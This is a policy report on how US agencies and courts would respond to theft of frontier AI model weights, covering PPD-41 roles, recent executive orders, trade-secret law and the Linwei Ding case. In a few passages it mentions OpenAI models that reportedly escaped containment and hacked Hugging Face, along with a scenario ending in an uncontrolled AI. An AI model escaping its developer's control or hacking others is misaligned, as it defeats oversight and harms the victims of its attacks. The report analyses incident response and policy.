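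Members of both parties were critical. The Republican chair and senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee asked for a briefing in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), concerned that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the attack as it happened. On August 10, Representative Casar (2026) and 28 colleagues asked for the logs and OpenAI's internal rules on when to tell police, government agencies and other developers about such an incident.

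OpenAI replied on August 31, mostly by pointing to its published reports and those of outside researchers. Representative Casar called this "insufficient". OpenAI had not released the logs, and its reply did not name any agency it had informed. The outside researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, had six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, which left out the first signs in May and the later break-in on OpenAI's own network.

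Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI in September and called the company's conduct "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI answered that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear at Hawley's hearing on September 30.

The criticism of the detection is hard to dispute, since OpenAI accepts much of it. OpenAI has a better case on disclosure, because it went public within a day of making the connection and published a detailed technical account five weeks later. But it chose what outsiders could check. After a theft of weights, a developer would have even more reason to withhold information, because publishing details could help the thief or attract others to the same weakness.

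Little is publicly known about what federal agencies did. Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* that the White House was monitoring the incident. The FBI declined to comment.

### What developers have promised to do after a theft

Developers have published far more about preventing theft than about responding to it. Anthropic came closest to a specific commitment in the 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It promised to prepare and practise procedures for a security incident involving model weights, but the policy did not describe them. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to keep staff on call around the clock for security incidents, but the framework had no separate steps for stolen weights. The 2025 frameworks from Google DeepMind and Meta focused on preventing theft.

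In August 2025, xAI promised to notify law enforcement if it learned of an imminent threat of a seriously harmful event. It also listed cutting off users' accounts and temporarily shutting down the system as responses, but neither would work on a stolen copy.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it would write down who may isolate systems, pause work and coordinate the notification of affected parties. The plan is meant for misbehaving models, but much of it would also help against a human thief. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to publish how they respond to critical safety incidents. The law counts the theft of weights as such an incident only if someone is hurt, so a developer could comply without publishing a plan for a theft that hurts no one.

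The firmest deadline for reporting a theft is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and xAI signed its safety chapter, while Meta refused to sign. The code calls for developers to send an initial report to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, explicitly including the exfiltration of weights. An American developer that did only what it had publicly committed to do might therefore report a theft to the EU before telling the US government.

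## Which federal agency would be in charge?

The federal government splits the response to a major cyber incident among three leads, so no single agency would run the whole response. The FBI pursues the attackers, the cybersecurity agency CISA helps the victims, and the Director of National Intelligence pulls together the intelligence. This division suits an attack that damages a network, but a thief who copies a model's weights may leave the developer's network running normally, and most of the harm would come from what the thief later does with the model. No public rule assigns any agency to judge how dangerous the stolen model is or to warn the people the thief could attack with it.

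### The 2016 directive

The division comes from *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination*, usually called PPD-41, which President Obama issued in July 2016. MeriTalk's *New White House Directive Amps Up Federal Cyber Response* quotes Lisa Monaco, Obama's homeland security adviser, as saying the directive would help answer a question she heard too often after attacks: "who do I call for help?" In principle a developer needs to make only one call, because the first agency to learn of an incident must quickly tell the others.

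The Justice Department, acting through the FBI and a joint task force, leads threat response, which means investigating at the victim's site, collecting evidence, identifying the attackers and finding ways to disrupt them. The directive gives the FBI this job because a foreign state could often be behind a serious incident. The FBI can therefore take the lead before the developer knows whether the attackers are spies or criminals.

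Homeland Security leads asset response, which means helping the victim repair its systems and finding others with the same weakness. It does this through a centre that is now part of CISA. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support, which includes combining what different agencies know and finding the gaps in that knowledge.

A lead agency coordinates the other agencies working on its part of the response, but they keep control of their own people and equipment, and the directive does not change any agency's legal powers. The FBI, for example, could not order the Commerce Department to restrict an export or the National Security Agency (NSA) to break into a foreign server.

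The fourth job is managing the incident's effects on the victim's own business. A private victim does this itself, and the government typically stays out. That makes sense when hackers lock up a retailer's computers, because the retailer suffers most of the harm. But after a theft of weights, much of the harm could fall on people who have never dealt with the developer.

### When an incident counts as significant

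Some of the directive's procedures apply only to a "significant cyber incident", one likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. Agencies grade incidents on a six-level scale that the White House released with the directive, and those at level 3 or above are significant.

| Level | Name | Expected effect on national security, public safety, the economy and similar interests |
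|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | None worth acting on, or no evidence of an incident |
| 1 | Low | Unlikely to have an effect |
| 2 | Medium | May have an effect |
| 3 | High | Likely to have a demonstrable effect |
| 4 | Severe | Likely to have a significant effect |
| 5 | Emergency | Imminent threat to large-scale critical services, the stability of the government or American lives |

The scale also ranks attackers' typical aims, with stealing sensitive information below destroying data or causing physical damage. An official who applied it mechanically might therefore grade a theft of weights too low. But the government has treated pure espionage as significant before. In December 2020, investigators found that hackers had used updates to SolarWinds software to spy on federal agencies and companies. Although the victims' networks had kept working for months, the government set up a full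 coordination group within days of the discovery.

The grade for stolen weights would depend mostly on the model's capabilities. An unreleased model with unusual hacking skills could reach level 3 on the first day, even if nobody had used it yet. A model only slightly better than those anyone can download might stay at level 2. Officials can't settle the grade until someone tells them what the model can do.

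The definition could also cause a smaller problem, because a cyber incident has to happen on or through a computer network. That would probably cover an engineer copying the weights from a company server onto a portable drive, but it might not cover a burglar taking a backup drive from a shelf. The FBI could still investigate the burglary, but the other agencies would have to improvise.

### The coordination group

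For significant incidents, the agencies work through a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. It normally includes the three lead agencies and can bring in other agencies, state governments, foreign partners and private companies. The White House can order a group, or any two of the agencies that regularly take part in cyber policy can request one. Homeland Security keeps a list of companies whose failure it thinks could be catastrophic for a region or the country, and the government must form a group if the incident hits one of them. It is not publicly known whether any frontier developer is on that list, but the FBI and CISA could request a group either way.

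The *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (Obama, 2016) makes the group responsible for sharing intelligence, planning the response and keeping public statements consistent. The group dissolves when the incident no longer requires special coordination or more than one agency, and a review follows within 30 days. This timetable fits an intrusion that ends when responders remove the intruder. A stolen model could remain useful for a year or more, so the group might dissolve while the thief was still using it, and the directive doesn't provide for any monitoring after that.

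Under the directive, agencies should also generally let the victim decide when to notify other companies and the public. If there is a significant federal interest in speaking publicly, agencies can do so after coordinating with the victim as far as possible. A developer that wanted to keep a theft quiet could therefore delay a warning but not veto it.

### The White House's part

A White House committee called the Cyber Response Group sits above the coordination group. Its members are senior officials from the departments of State, Treasury, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, along with the CIA, the NSA, the FBI and others. It settles disputes between agencies and draws up options for the National Security Council's more senior committees, which can refer a decision to the president. Commerce therefore takes part in policy discussions, although it leads none of the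 three lines of work.

Obama's annex named the White House cybersecurity coordinator, "or an equivalent successor", as the committee's chair. The first Trump administration abolished that post in 2018, and it is not publicly clear who chairs the committee now. One candidate is the National Cyber Director, a post Congress created in 2021. The director's legal duties include coordinating the federal response to major cyberattacks.

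The post of national cyber director has just changed hands. *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* (Geller, 2026) reports that Cairncross lost favour after clashing with other officials over AI security. *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton is filling in until the Senate confirms a successor. President Trump plans to nominate Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer.

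Clayton already had two related jobs, as Director of National Intelligence and as the president's "AI czar". As AI czar, he leads the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force that Trump announced on October 4. NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) quotes Trump as saying it will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers and religious groups. Trump did not explain what powers it would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out the next day.

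If a developer reported a theft in early December 2026, Clayton would be responsible for the intelligence, the White House's cyber office and its AI task force. This could speed up the response, since fewer people would have to agree. It could also create a conflict of interest. If the intelligence agencies had learned of the theft from a spy, they might not want to warn companies for fear of exposing the spy, and the White House official weighing the companies' interests would also be the head of those agencies.

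### What is in force, and who is left to carry it out

PPD-41 appears to be still in force, since no later president has publicly revoked it. The plan for carrying it out, the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, dates from 2016, six years before ChatGPT was released. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) was a draft for public comment. The comment period closed in February 2025, according to CISA's *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*, and no final version appears to have followed. Officials would therefore be working from the 2016 plan or the unadopted draft.

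CISA has lost the most people. About 1,000 employees, close to a third of its workforce, left in 2025. It is hiring again. Sabin reports that about 400 candidates are going through hiring or security clearance, and at least 600 more hires are planned. That would roughly make up the losses, but new staff take time to clear and train. Nick Andersen is the agency's acting director. Senators from both parties oppose Trump's nominee for the permanent job, Mike LoSapio of the software company Palantir.

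In its October 2026 strategy, CISA reaffirmed most of its existing roles and promised to start a review of its core services within 60 days (Starks, 2026, *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years*). In November, it gave staff guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks and the agency's ability to respond (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*).

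The other bodies have also faced cuts or had staff diverted. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, Clayton's predecessor, announced that she would shrink the intelligence director's office by more than 40%. She also planned to move the main functions of its cyber centre, which PPD-41 names as the intelligence lead, to other parts of the office. The National Cyber Director's office has shrunk too. Nearly a quarter of FBI agents were assigned to immigration enforcement, according to figures that Senator Mark Warner released in October 2025, and it is unclear how many have since returned to other work.

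These shortages would matter less in a theft of model weights than in an attack on hundreds of hospitals. A frontier developer has its own security staff and can afford outside experts, so it may not need much technical help from CISA. It would need people who can get a warrant, read foreign intelligence or reach thousands of possible victims.

### Tasks with and without a lead

| Task after a theft of weights | Named lead |
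|---|---|
| Investigate the intrusion and identify the thief | FBI |
| Help the developer secure its network | CISA |
| Find other companies with the same security hole | CISA |
| Combine intelligence about the thief | Director of National Intelligence |
| Judge what the stolen model can do | None |
| Warn people the thief could use the model against | None for this task, though CISA could warn critical infrastructure |
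| Decide on action abroad | No agency; the White House committees and, if necessary, the president |

Several bodies could help to judge the model's abilities. The developer knows it best, the NSA could test its hacking skills, the Energy Department's laboratories know about nuclear weapons, and the Commerce Department has an AI testing centre. They could disagree, because a developer facing lawsuits has a reason to play down the danger, while an intelligence agency might prefer to assume the worst. Neither PPD-41 nor its annex specifies whose view would determine the severity grade.

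Warning potential victims of the stolen model would be difficult. CISA's job under the directive includes finding organisations at risk from "the same or similar vulnerabilities". That covers another AI company using the same faulty software, but not a water utility that the thief might attack with the model, because the utility has no weakness in common with the developer. CISA regularly warns utilities about threats and could do so here, but utilities wouldn't learn what to fix from a warning that someone has a better hacking tool. If the model's most dangerous skill were in biology, CISA would be the wrong agency to issue warnings, and the health department would probably have to take over.

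No agency is in charge of action abroad, which looks deliberate. Disrupting a criminal gang in a friendly country is mostly police work, which the FBI can arrange with its counterparts there. An operation against a foreign government could bring retaliation, so it makes sense for the president to decide. But this arrangement is slow, because the options have to go through at least one committee, which will want to know who stole the weights and how dangerous the model is.

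### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, contains the newest federal rules on frontier models. It lists protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries as a policy aim. A theft would not trigger any of the tasks it sets, but some of them could be useful after one.

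| Body | Task under the order | Possible use after a theft |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Decide, from classified tests of hacking ability, which models count as "covered frontier models" | Officials might already know how well the stolen model can hack |
| Treasury | Set up a clearinghouse, with the NSA and CISA, to find software flaws and coordinate fixes | It could hurry out fixes for flaws the stolen model might find |
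| CISA | Strengthen civilian agencies' defences and help hospitals, local banks and utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate | Defenders could use the original model to look for the same flaws as the thief |
| Commerce | Advise on the tests and on the arrangements with developers, through its standards institute, NIST | No specific task |
| Justice | Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to hack | It could prosecute a thief who hacked with the stolen model |

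The NSA's tests could save the most time. The order asks developers to let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. If the NSA had already examined the stolen model, it could tell the Cyber Response Group within hours what the thief could do with it, at least for hacking. The order doesn't require tests of biological or chemical skills.

Developers can refuse to give the NSA access to their models. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." That is formally true, but the NSA would struggle to test an unreleased model that its developer wouldn't share. Breaking Defense also reports that an earlier version of the order had a 90-day preview, which Trump rejected hours before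 he was due to sign it.

The preview's timing leaves another gap, because it is for models that a developer is about to share with others. A research prototype that only the developer's staff use might never go through it, and OpenAI's prototype in the Hugging Face break-in was that kind of model. A thief might well want such a model most, since nobody can buy access to it.

The clearinghouse was due by July 2, and the tests and the arrangements with developers by August 1. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order came with no new money and that the Treasury had not specifically asked for any to run the clearinghouse. It also warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target. If agencies held copies of the weights, thieves could also steal them from the government,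 though the order mentions only "access".

Three days after the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, a counterpart that covers the national security agencies' classified systems. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum directs the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI. This work is mainly preventive, but a developer that already knew whom to call at the NSA would lose less time after a theft.

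### CAISI, the AI Action Plan and the "kill switch" bill

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. The first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, gave it access to major new models before and after their release. After a theft, CAISI could test the stolen version or check the developer's own results. But it can't demand access, investigate anyone or order a developer to do anything.

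*After Mythos*, a May 2026 memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that CAISI has most of the government's expertise on frontier AI but lacks the legal authority and money to match. The memo recommends that Congress establish CAISI in law and give it at least $84 million a year. It also notes that CAISI's agreements seem to cover only models that companies intend to release. CAISI and the NSA may therefore both be missing the same unreleased models.

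The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 came closer to planning for an emergency. It called for NIST and CAISI to help include AI in the standards and equipment that incident response teams use. CISA was to revise its response playbooks for federal agencies so that security chiefs would consult AI officials, including CAISI. These changes are sensible for an agency whose own AI system is attacked. The plan also called for the government to help protect developers from hackers and insiders, but it didn't assign responsibility for responding after weights are stolen.

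A House bill unveiled on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in, would strengthen the government's powers by letting it shut down or restrict risky AI models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. There is no sign that Congress has passed it. A shutdown order under the bill, like Commerce's June order to Anthropic, wouldn't reach a copy on the thief's own computers. It might help if the thief were renting computers from an American cloud company, but only after someone had found the copy.

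### A weights-theft scenario from 2024

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how the government might handle such a theft. In its scenario, an American developer has built a model that can plan, run experiments and speed up AI research, but pauses the work because its safeguards aren't ready. Intelligence agencies see signs that foreign governments know about the model and may try to steal it. A foreign power then gets the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to build stronger ones. The scenario ends with either an AI system that nobody controls or a rival with powerful new weapons.

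Wasil and colleagues' paper has a section on preventing the theft but none on responding to it. They argue that stolen weights can't be "unreleased" and that the government would have few options after a theft, so most of the preparation should go into prevention. They suggest securing the data centre, disrupting the attacker's operations in advance and, for the most dangerous models, moving the research into a secure national laboratory. They also want intelligence agencies to concentrate on detecting a planned theft, since a warning afterwards is less useful.

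Prevention deserves most of the money, since a thief can copy the file faster than any agency can act. Planning a response is still worthwhile. If the stolen model were powerful enough to change the balance between countries quickly, there might be little time to act, but with a less powerful model there could be weeks or months in which to fix software, warn likely targets and make the model harder to use. Planning also costs little compared with securing a data centre against a foreign intelligence service.

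Wasil and colleagues named several gaps in the government's preparations. None has fully closed.

| Gap in 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The government might learn late about a model's dangerous abilities | Smaller for hacking, if developers cooperate with the NSA; wider in other ways, because Trump ended Biden's reporting rules |
| Officials might not know whom to alert | Smaller: there is an AI lead in the White House, but no public procedure for reaching him |
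| No office for AI emergencies | Open: Clayton's task force has no announced emergency role |
| No plans for particular AI emergencies | Open: the government has published no plan for stolen weights |
| Too few drills | Smaller: CISA ran two exercises on AI incidents with companies in 2024 |
| Unclear division of duties between agencies | Smaller for testing models before release; open after a theft |
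| Weak protection for weights | Smaller: the June 2026 memorandum tells security agencies to help, but developers can decline |

Losing the reporting rules is a step backwards. Under President Biden's 2023 executive order, developers of the most powerful models had to tell the government who held the weights, how they protected them and what safety tests had found. Wasil and colleagues thought those rules were a useful start and wanted to extend them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so officials now depend mostly on what developers choose to share.

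### An emergency council, or the existing arrangements?

Rosen and Covino propose two new bodies. A Rapid Emergency Assessment Council for Threats (REACT) would start work when an AI incident passed a preset severity threshold. A National AI Reserve Corps would consist of outside experts whom the government had vetted and cleared beforehand and could hire at short notice. REACT would call on these experts to assess the threat and the plans for dealing with it.

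The government arguably doesn't need another council. It can form a coordination group within days, as it did after SolarWinds, and PPD-41 already allows that group to include companies and other outsiders. The Cyber Response Group can bring in Commerce, the NSA and the State Department. A new council would have to work out its relationship with both groups and with Clayton's task force, possibly during an emergency. It also wouldn't fix CISA's staff shortage or leadership turnover.

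The existing arrangements are much weaker on expertise. Most of the coordination group's members know about hacking and could probably find out how the thief got in. They would have more trouble working out how easily someone could fine-tune away the model's refusals, how many chips it needs, or whether it could help make a weapon. Many of the people who can answer these questions work for AI companies. Without a clearance, they can't see the intelligence about the thief, and getting one from scratch can take months.

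The reserve therefore looks more useful than the council, and it could serve the coordination group directly. But many of the best candidates work for the victim or its competitors, and a competitor's engineer would learn a lot from examining a stolen model. The government would need enough academics, former employees and laboratory scientists, and rules on who may see what.

The idea of setting a threshold in advance is also worth keeping. The current severity scale measures likely harm to the country but gives officials no way to turn a model's test results into a grade. The White House could fill that gap without a new council by naming one agency to make the assessment and stating which results would put a theft at level 3. The NSA is the obvious choice to assess hacking risks, while CAISI and the Energy Department's laboratories could divide up the other dangers. These agencies would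 need the test results before a theft, because a developer still removing an intruder may not be able to produce them quickly.

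## What could the FBI and federal prosecutors do?

The FBI could start investigating the day it learned of a theft and could search a suspect's home in the United States within about a week. A conviction would probably take years. Agents might never make an arrest if the thief stayed in a country that won't hand over suspects, such as Russia or China.

### Police work and counterintelligence

The FBI investigates federal crimes and leads counterintelligence inside the United States, which means finding foreign spies and stopping or hindering their work. Criminal investigators want evidence that will hold up in court and, usually, an arrest, while counterintelligence agents want to know which foreign service is involved, what it is after and who is helping it. The counterintelligence agents may then disrupt the operation without a trial, for example by getting a diplomat expelled or persuading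 the spy to change sides.

The same team can handle both the intelligence investigation and the criminal case. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, legal rules and Justice Department practice kept intelligence agents and prosecutors largely apart. Congress and a special appeals court had removed most of that barrier by the end of 2002.

The two aims can still conflict. If agents arrest an engineer on the first day, they may secure the only copy of the weights, but the arrest will warn the foreign officer who recruited the engineer to disappear. Watching for a month may let agents identify the whole network, but the engineer could send the weights abroad in that time. An early arrest seems better as long as the weights may still be in the country.

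A trial also puts intelligence at risk. Prosecutors must give the defence any evidence that helps it, and some of that may come from a spy or a tapped foreign network. The Classified Information Procedures Act lets a judge approve summaries in place of classified documents. If a summary isn't enough, the government may have to drop the charge to protect the source.

### What agents can do quickly

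| Step | What agents need | How fast | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | The person's agreement | Same day | It alerts the suspect, who can refuse to talk |
| Preservation request to an online service | Nothing from a court | Same day | The service must keep its records for 90 days, but agents can't read them yet |
| Search warrant | A judge's finding of probable cause | Hours if urgent, otherwise days | It doesn't authorise a search of a home abroad |
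| Foreign-intelligence surveillance order | Probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent | At once in an emergency | It isn't available against ordinary criminals |
| Border search | No warrant | As the traveller enters or leaves | Courts disagree about searches of electronic devices |
| Arrest | Probable cause, and usually a warrant | Hours to days | Prosecutors then have 30 days to get an indictment |

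Agents should send preservation requests first, because they take little effort and cloud companies routinely delete old logs. Agents can renew a request for another 90 days while they gather enough evidence for a warrant. A warrant requires "probable cause", which means roughly a fair chance that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. This is much less than a jury needs to convict. With a warrant, agents can make an American cloud company hand over a customer's files even if it stores them abroad.

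The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, issues surveillance orders. In an emergency, the attorney general can approve the surveillance immediately and apply to the court within seven days. This could be the quickest way to find out whether a suspected engineer is reporting to a foreign service. But the FBI would need evidence that the suspect was acting for a foreign government, or for a company that a foreign government directs and controls, and working for a Chinese company wouldn't be enough on its own.

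A border search could stop an engineer carrying the weights out on a portable drive. Officers may look through a traveller's device without a warrant. However, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled in 2019 that they may search a phone only for illegal material, not for general evidence of a crime. Stolen weights would arguably count as illegal material, but if the drive were encrypted, officers might not be able to tell what was on it before the flight left.

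### The three main offences

| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum for one person, per count |
|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage, 18 USC 1831 | The person knowingly stole, copied or received a trade secret, and intended or knew that this would benefit a foreign government or a body acting for it | 15 years and $5 million |
| Theft of trade secrets, 18 USC 1832 | The person knowingly took a secret connected with a commercial product or service, meaning to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner | 10 years and $250,000 |
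| Computer intrusion, 18 USC 1030 | The person intentionally got into a computer without permission, or beyond their permission, and obtained information | Usually 5 years if the information is worth over $5,000 or the motive is profit; 10 for a repeat offender |

The espionage law has the heaviest penalty, but its extra element is the hardest to prove. The Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, a model instruction for juries in California and other western states, requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant intended or knew that a foreign government, "instrumentality" or agent would benefit. The Justice Department's *1128. 18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Four*, an archived guide for prosecutors, says a company can be an instrumentality if a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors it. A private Chinese start-up wouldn't normally meet that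 test.

Ordinary trade-secret theft requires no foreign link, but prosecutors must prove more elements than for economic espionage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*. One is that the defendant intended to benefit someone economically. An employee who published the weights on principle might argue that they had no such intent. Prosecutors could answer that every company that downloaded the file would gain.

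In 2012, an appeals court threw out the conviction of a Goldman Sachs programmer who had copied the bank's trading software, because it found that the law didn't cover software the bank used internally and never meant to sell. Congress amended the law that year to include secrets related to a service in commerce, so it probably now covers a research model that only a developer's staff use.

The computer-intrusion law applies more readily to an outside hacker than to an insider. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people don't break it by misusing files they are entitled to open. An engineer whose job includes handling the weights would therefore probably escape this charge, though not the trade-secret charges.

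The U.S. Code also makes it economic espionage to receive, buy or possess a trade secret knowing that it was stolen, if there is a link to a foreign government. The law on ordinary trade secret theft has a matching clause. A court can fine a company convicted of economic espionage up to $10 million or three times what the secret was worth to it, including the research costs it avoided, whichever is greater. For a model that cost $200 million to develop, the fine could reach $600 million, though collecting it would be harder if the company had no American assets.

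### Whether weights are a trade secret

The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))* gives juries three tests for whether information is a trade secret. The information must be secret, its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must be valuable because it is secret. The U.S. Code (2021) covers scientific and technical information however it is stored, so it shouldn't matter that weights are billions of numbers no human can read.

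The unpublished weights of a frontier model should pass all three tests. Competitors can't get them lawfully, and customers pay for access that they wouldn't need if they had the file. The defence would probably focus on whether the developer's security was reasonable. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, lists the company's guards, badge readers, two-factor logins, network logs, staff training and confidentiality agreements. A frontier developer has similar measures. They need only be reasonable, and a successful theft doesn't prove that they weren't. But if the developer had ignored repeated warnings about its security, the defence would have a stronger argument.

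Publication can end trade secret protection, because a trade secret's value "consists of it not being known to others" (IPWatchdog, *Definition of a 'Trade Secret' Under the DTSA*, 2016). It is less clear how quickly this happens when a thief publishes the secret. In 2004 a California appeals court found that leaked code for unlocking DVDs had probably lost its protection because it had spread so widely online. The court accepted that a secret could stay protected if it appeared only briefly or somewhere obscure. A developer might therefore keep its rights if it got its weights taken down within an hour, but probably not if thousands of people had downloaded them.

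If the weights were posted online, prosecutors could still charge the original thief, because the weights were secret when they were stolen. Prosecuting people who downloaded the file later would be much harder. If a spy instead kept the weights private, they would remain a trade secret, and anyone who bought a copy knowing it was stolen could be committing a crime.

### Seizures and injunctions in civil court

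The developer can sue the thief under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 without waiting for prosecutors. It can seek damages and an injunction, a court order barring the thief from using or passing on the secret. The attorney general can also ask a civil court for an injunction.

In "extraordinary circumstances", a court can order federal officers to seize property without warning the person who has it. LexBlog (2016) explains that Congress meant this for defendants who are about to flee the country or disclose the secret. An engineer who has the weights on a drive and a plane ticket would fit that description well. The court must hold a hearing within seven days of issuing the order, and a developer that obtains a wrongful seizure may have to pay damages.

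Courts have seldom used this power. Five Minute Law's *Ex Parte Seizure Orders Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017) found only one or two orders in the first year, mainly because an ordinary temporary restraining order is usually enough. To get a seizure order, the developer has to show that the defendant would evade a restraining order. IPWatchdog's *Ex Parte Seizures Five Years After the Enactment of the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2021) advises applicants to stress a defendant's computer skills, which suggest an ability to hide, spread or destroy files. That argument should be easy to make about someone who has stolen a frontier model.

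The bigger obstacle is that the developer must know who has the weights and roughly where they are. Fish & Richardson's *IP Law Essentials* notes that the law assumes an applicant has specific knowledge about the defendant. If an unknown hacker stole the weights, the developer would have nobody to name. The defendant must also actually possess the property. According to the Senate committee's report on the act, this requirement protects the operator of a server on which a thief has stored a secret. The developer could seize a laptop but probably not a copy in rented cloud storage, for which it would need the FBI to get a warrant.

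### The Linwei Ding case

The Ding case is the closest a federal court has come to trying the theft of a frontier model, though Ding did not take any weights. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* describes the material as details of Google's AI chips, the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, and a custom network card. Someone with those files would still have to build the machines and train a model.

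Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for its data centres. According to the indictment, Ding uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account from May 21, 2022, until May 2, 2023. Ding copied the text into Apple's Notes app on a work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which helped Ding avoid immediate detection. In June 2022, a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered Ding the job of chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. By May 2023, Ding had also founded a company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, to build software for running large clusters of AI chips.

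Google missed these uploads for months, even though its systems logged file transfers. It noticed a smaller batch that Ding sent from China to a different account on December 2, 2023. Ding told a Google investigator that the files were a record of past work, and signed a statement saying that no copies remained. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7.

Around December 29, Google learned that Ding had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing as its chief executive. Google cut off his access, searched the old logs and found more than 1,000 files. It also found that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office door while Ding was in China. On January 6, the day before the flight, the FBI searched Ding's home and seized the electronic devices there.

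| Event | Date | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| First upload | May 21, 2022 | |
| Last upload in the main series | May 2, 2023 | 11 months |
| Google finds those uploads | About December 29, 2023 | 8 months |
| FBI searches Ding's home | January 6, 2024 | 8 days |
| Arrest | Early March 2024 | 2 months |
| Guilty verdict | January 29, 2026 | Nearly 23 months |
| Sentence | September 1, 2026 | 7 months |

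The FBI acted quickly once Google knew what had happened. But Google took 19 months from Ding's first upload to detect the theft, and the verdict came more than three and a half years after that upload. By then, a stolen model might be weaker than models anyone could download for free. A company might detect the theft of weights sooner, because a weights file is far larger than the PDFs Ding uploaded. Still, Google had the logs all along and found the main theft only after it had another reason to look.

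### The verdict and what happened to it

Prosecutors started with the charges they could prove early and added more later. When Ding was arrested, they charged him with four counts of trade-secret theft, according to Tucker's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024). In February 2025 they raised this to seven counts and added seven of economic espionage, one for each category of secret. After an 11-day trial, the jury took three hours to convict him on all fourteen, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

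On August 20, less than seven months after the verdicts, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions but left the theft convictions in place, as reported in Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found a lack of evidence that Ding had intended or known that the Chinese government would benefit.

Timing was the main problem. Prosecutors had shown that Ding applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and hoped to sell to Chinese state bodies, but that evidence dated from autumn 2023, and the thefts they had presented to the jury ended that spring. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* quotes Chhabria as saying at a June hearing that it was a "real stretch" to find the necessary intent at the time of the uploads. Ding had downloaded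 the files to a personal computer in December 2023, after the contacts with state bodies, but the judge said prosecutors had not presented that download to the jury as a theft.

On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. The State Department has since sanctioned Ding's business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

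The sentence was short for a crime with a ten-year maximum on each count. Sentencing guidelines depend heavily on the loss the thief caused or intended, and the defence argued that Google had suffered no actual loss, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). The defence had also told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. In the August ruling, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

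Other engineers have received short sentences too. Peter Kim, who took Broadcom's secrets to a Chinese start-up, got eight months (Justice Department, *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*). Anthony Levandowski got 18 months for taking Google's self-driving car files (Justice Department, *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*), but President Trump pardoned him before the sentence began. Chenguang Gong, who copied more than 3,600 files, some of them on technology for detecting missile launches, got 46 months, the Justice Department announced.

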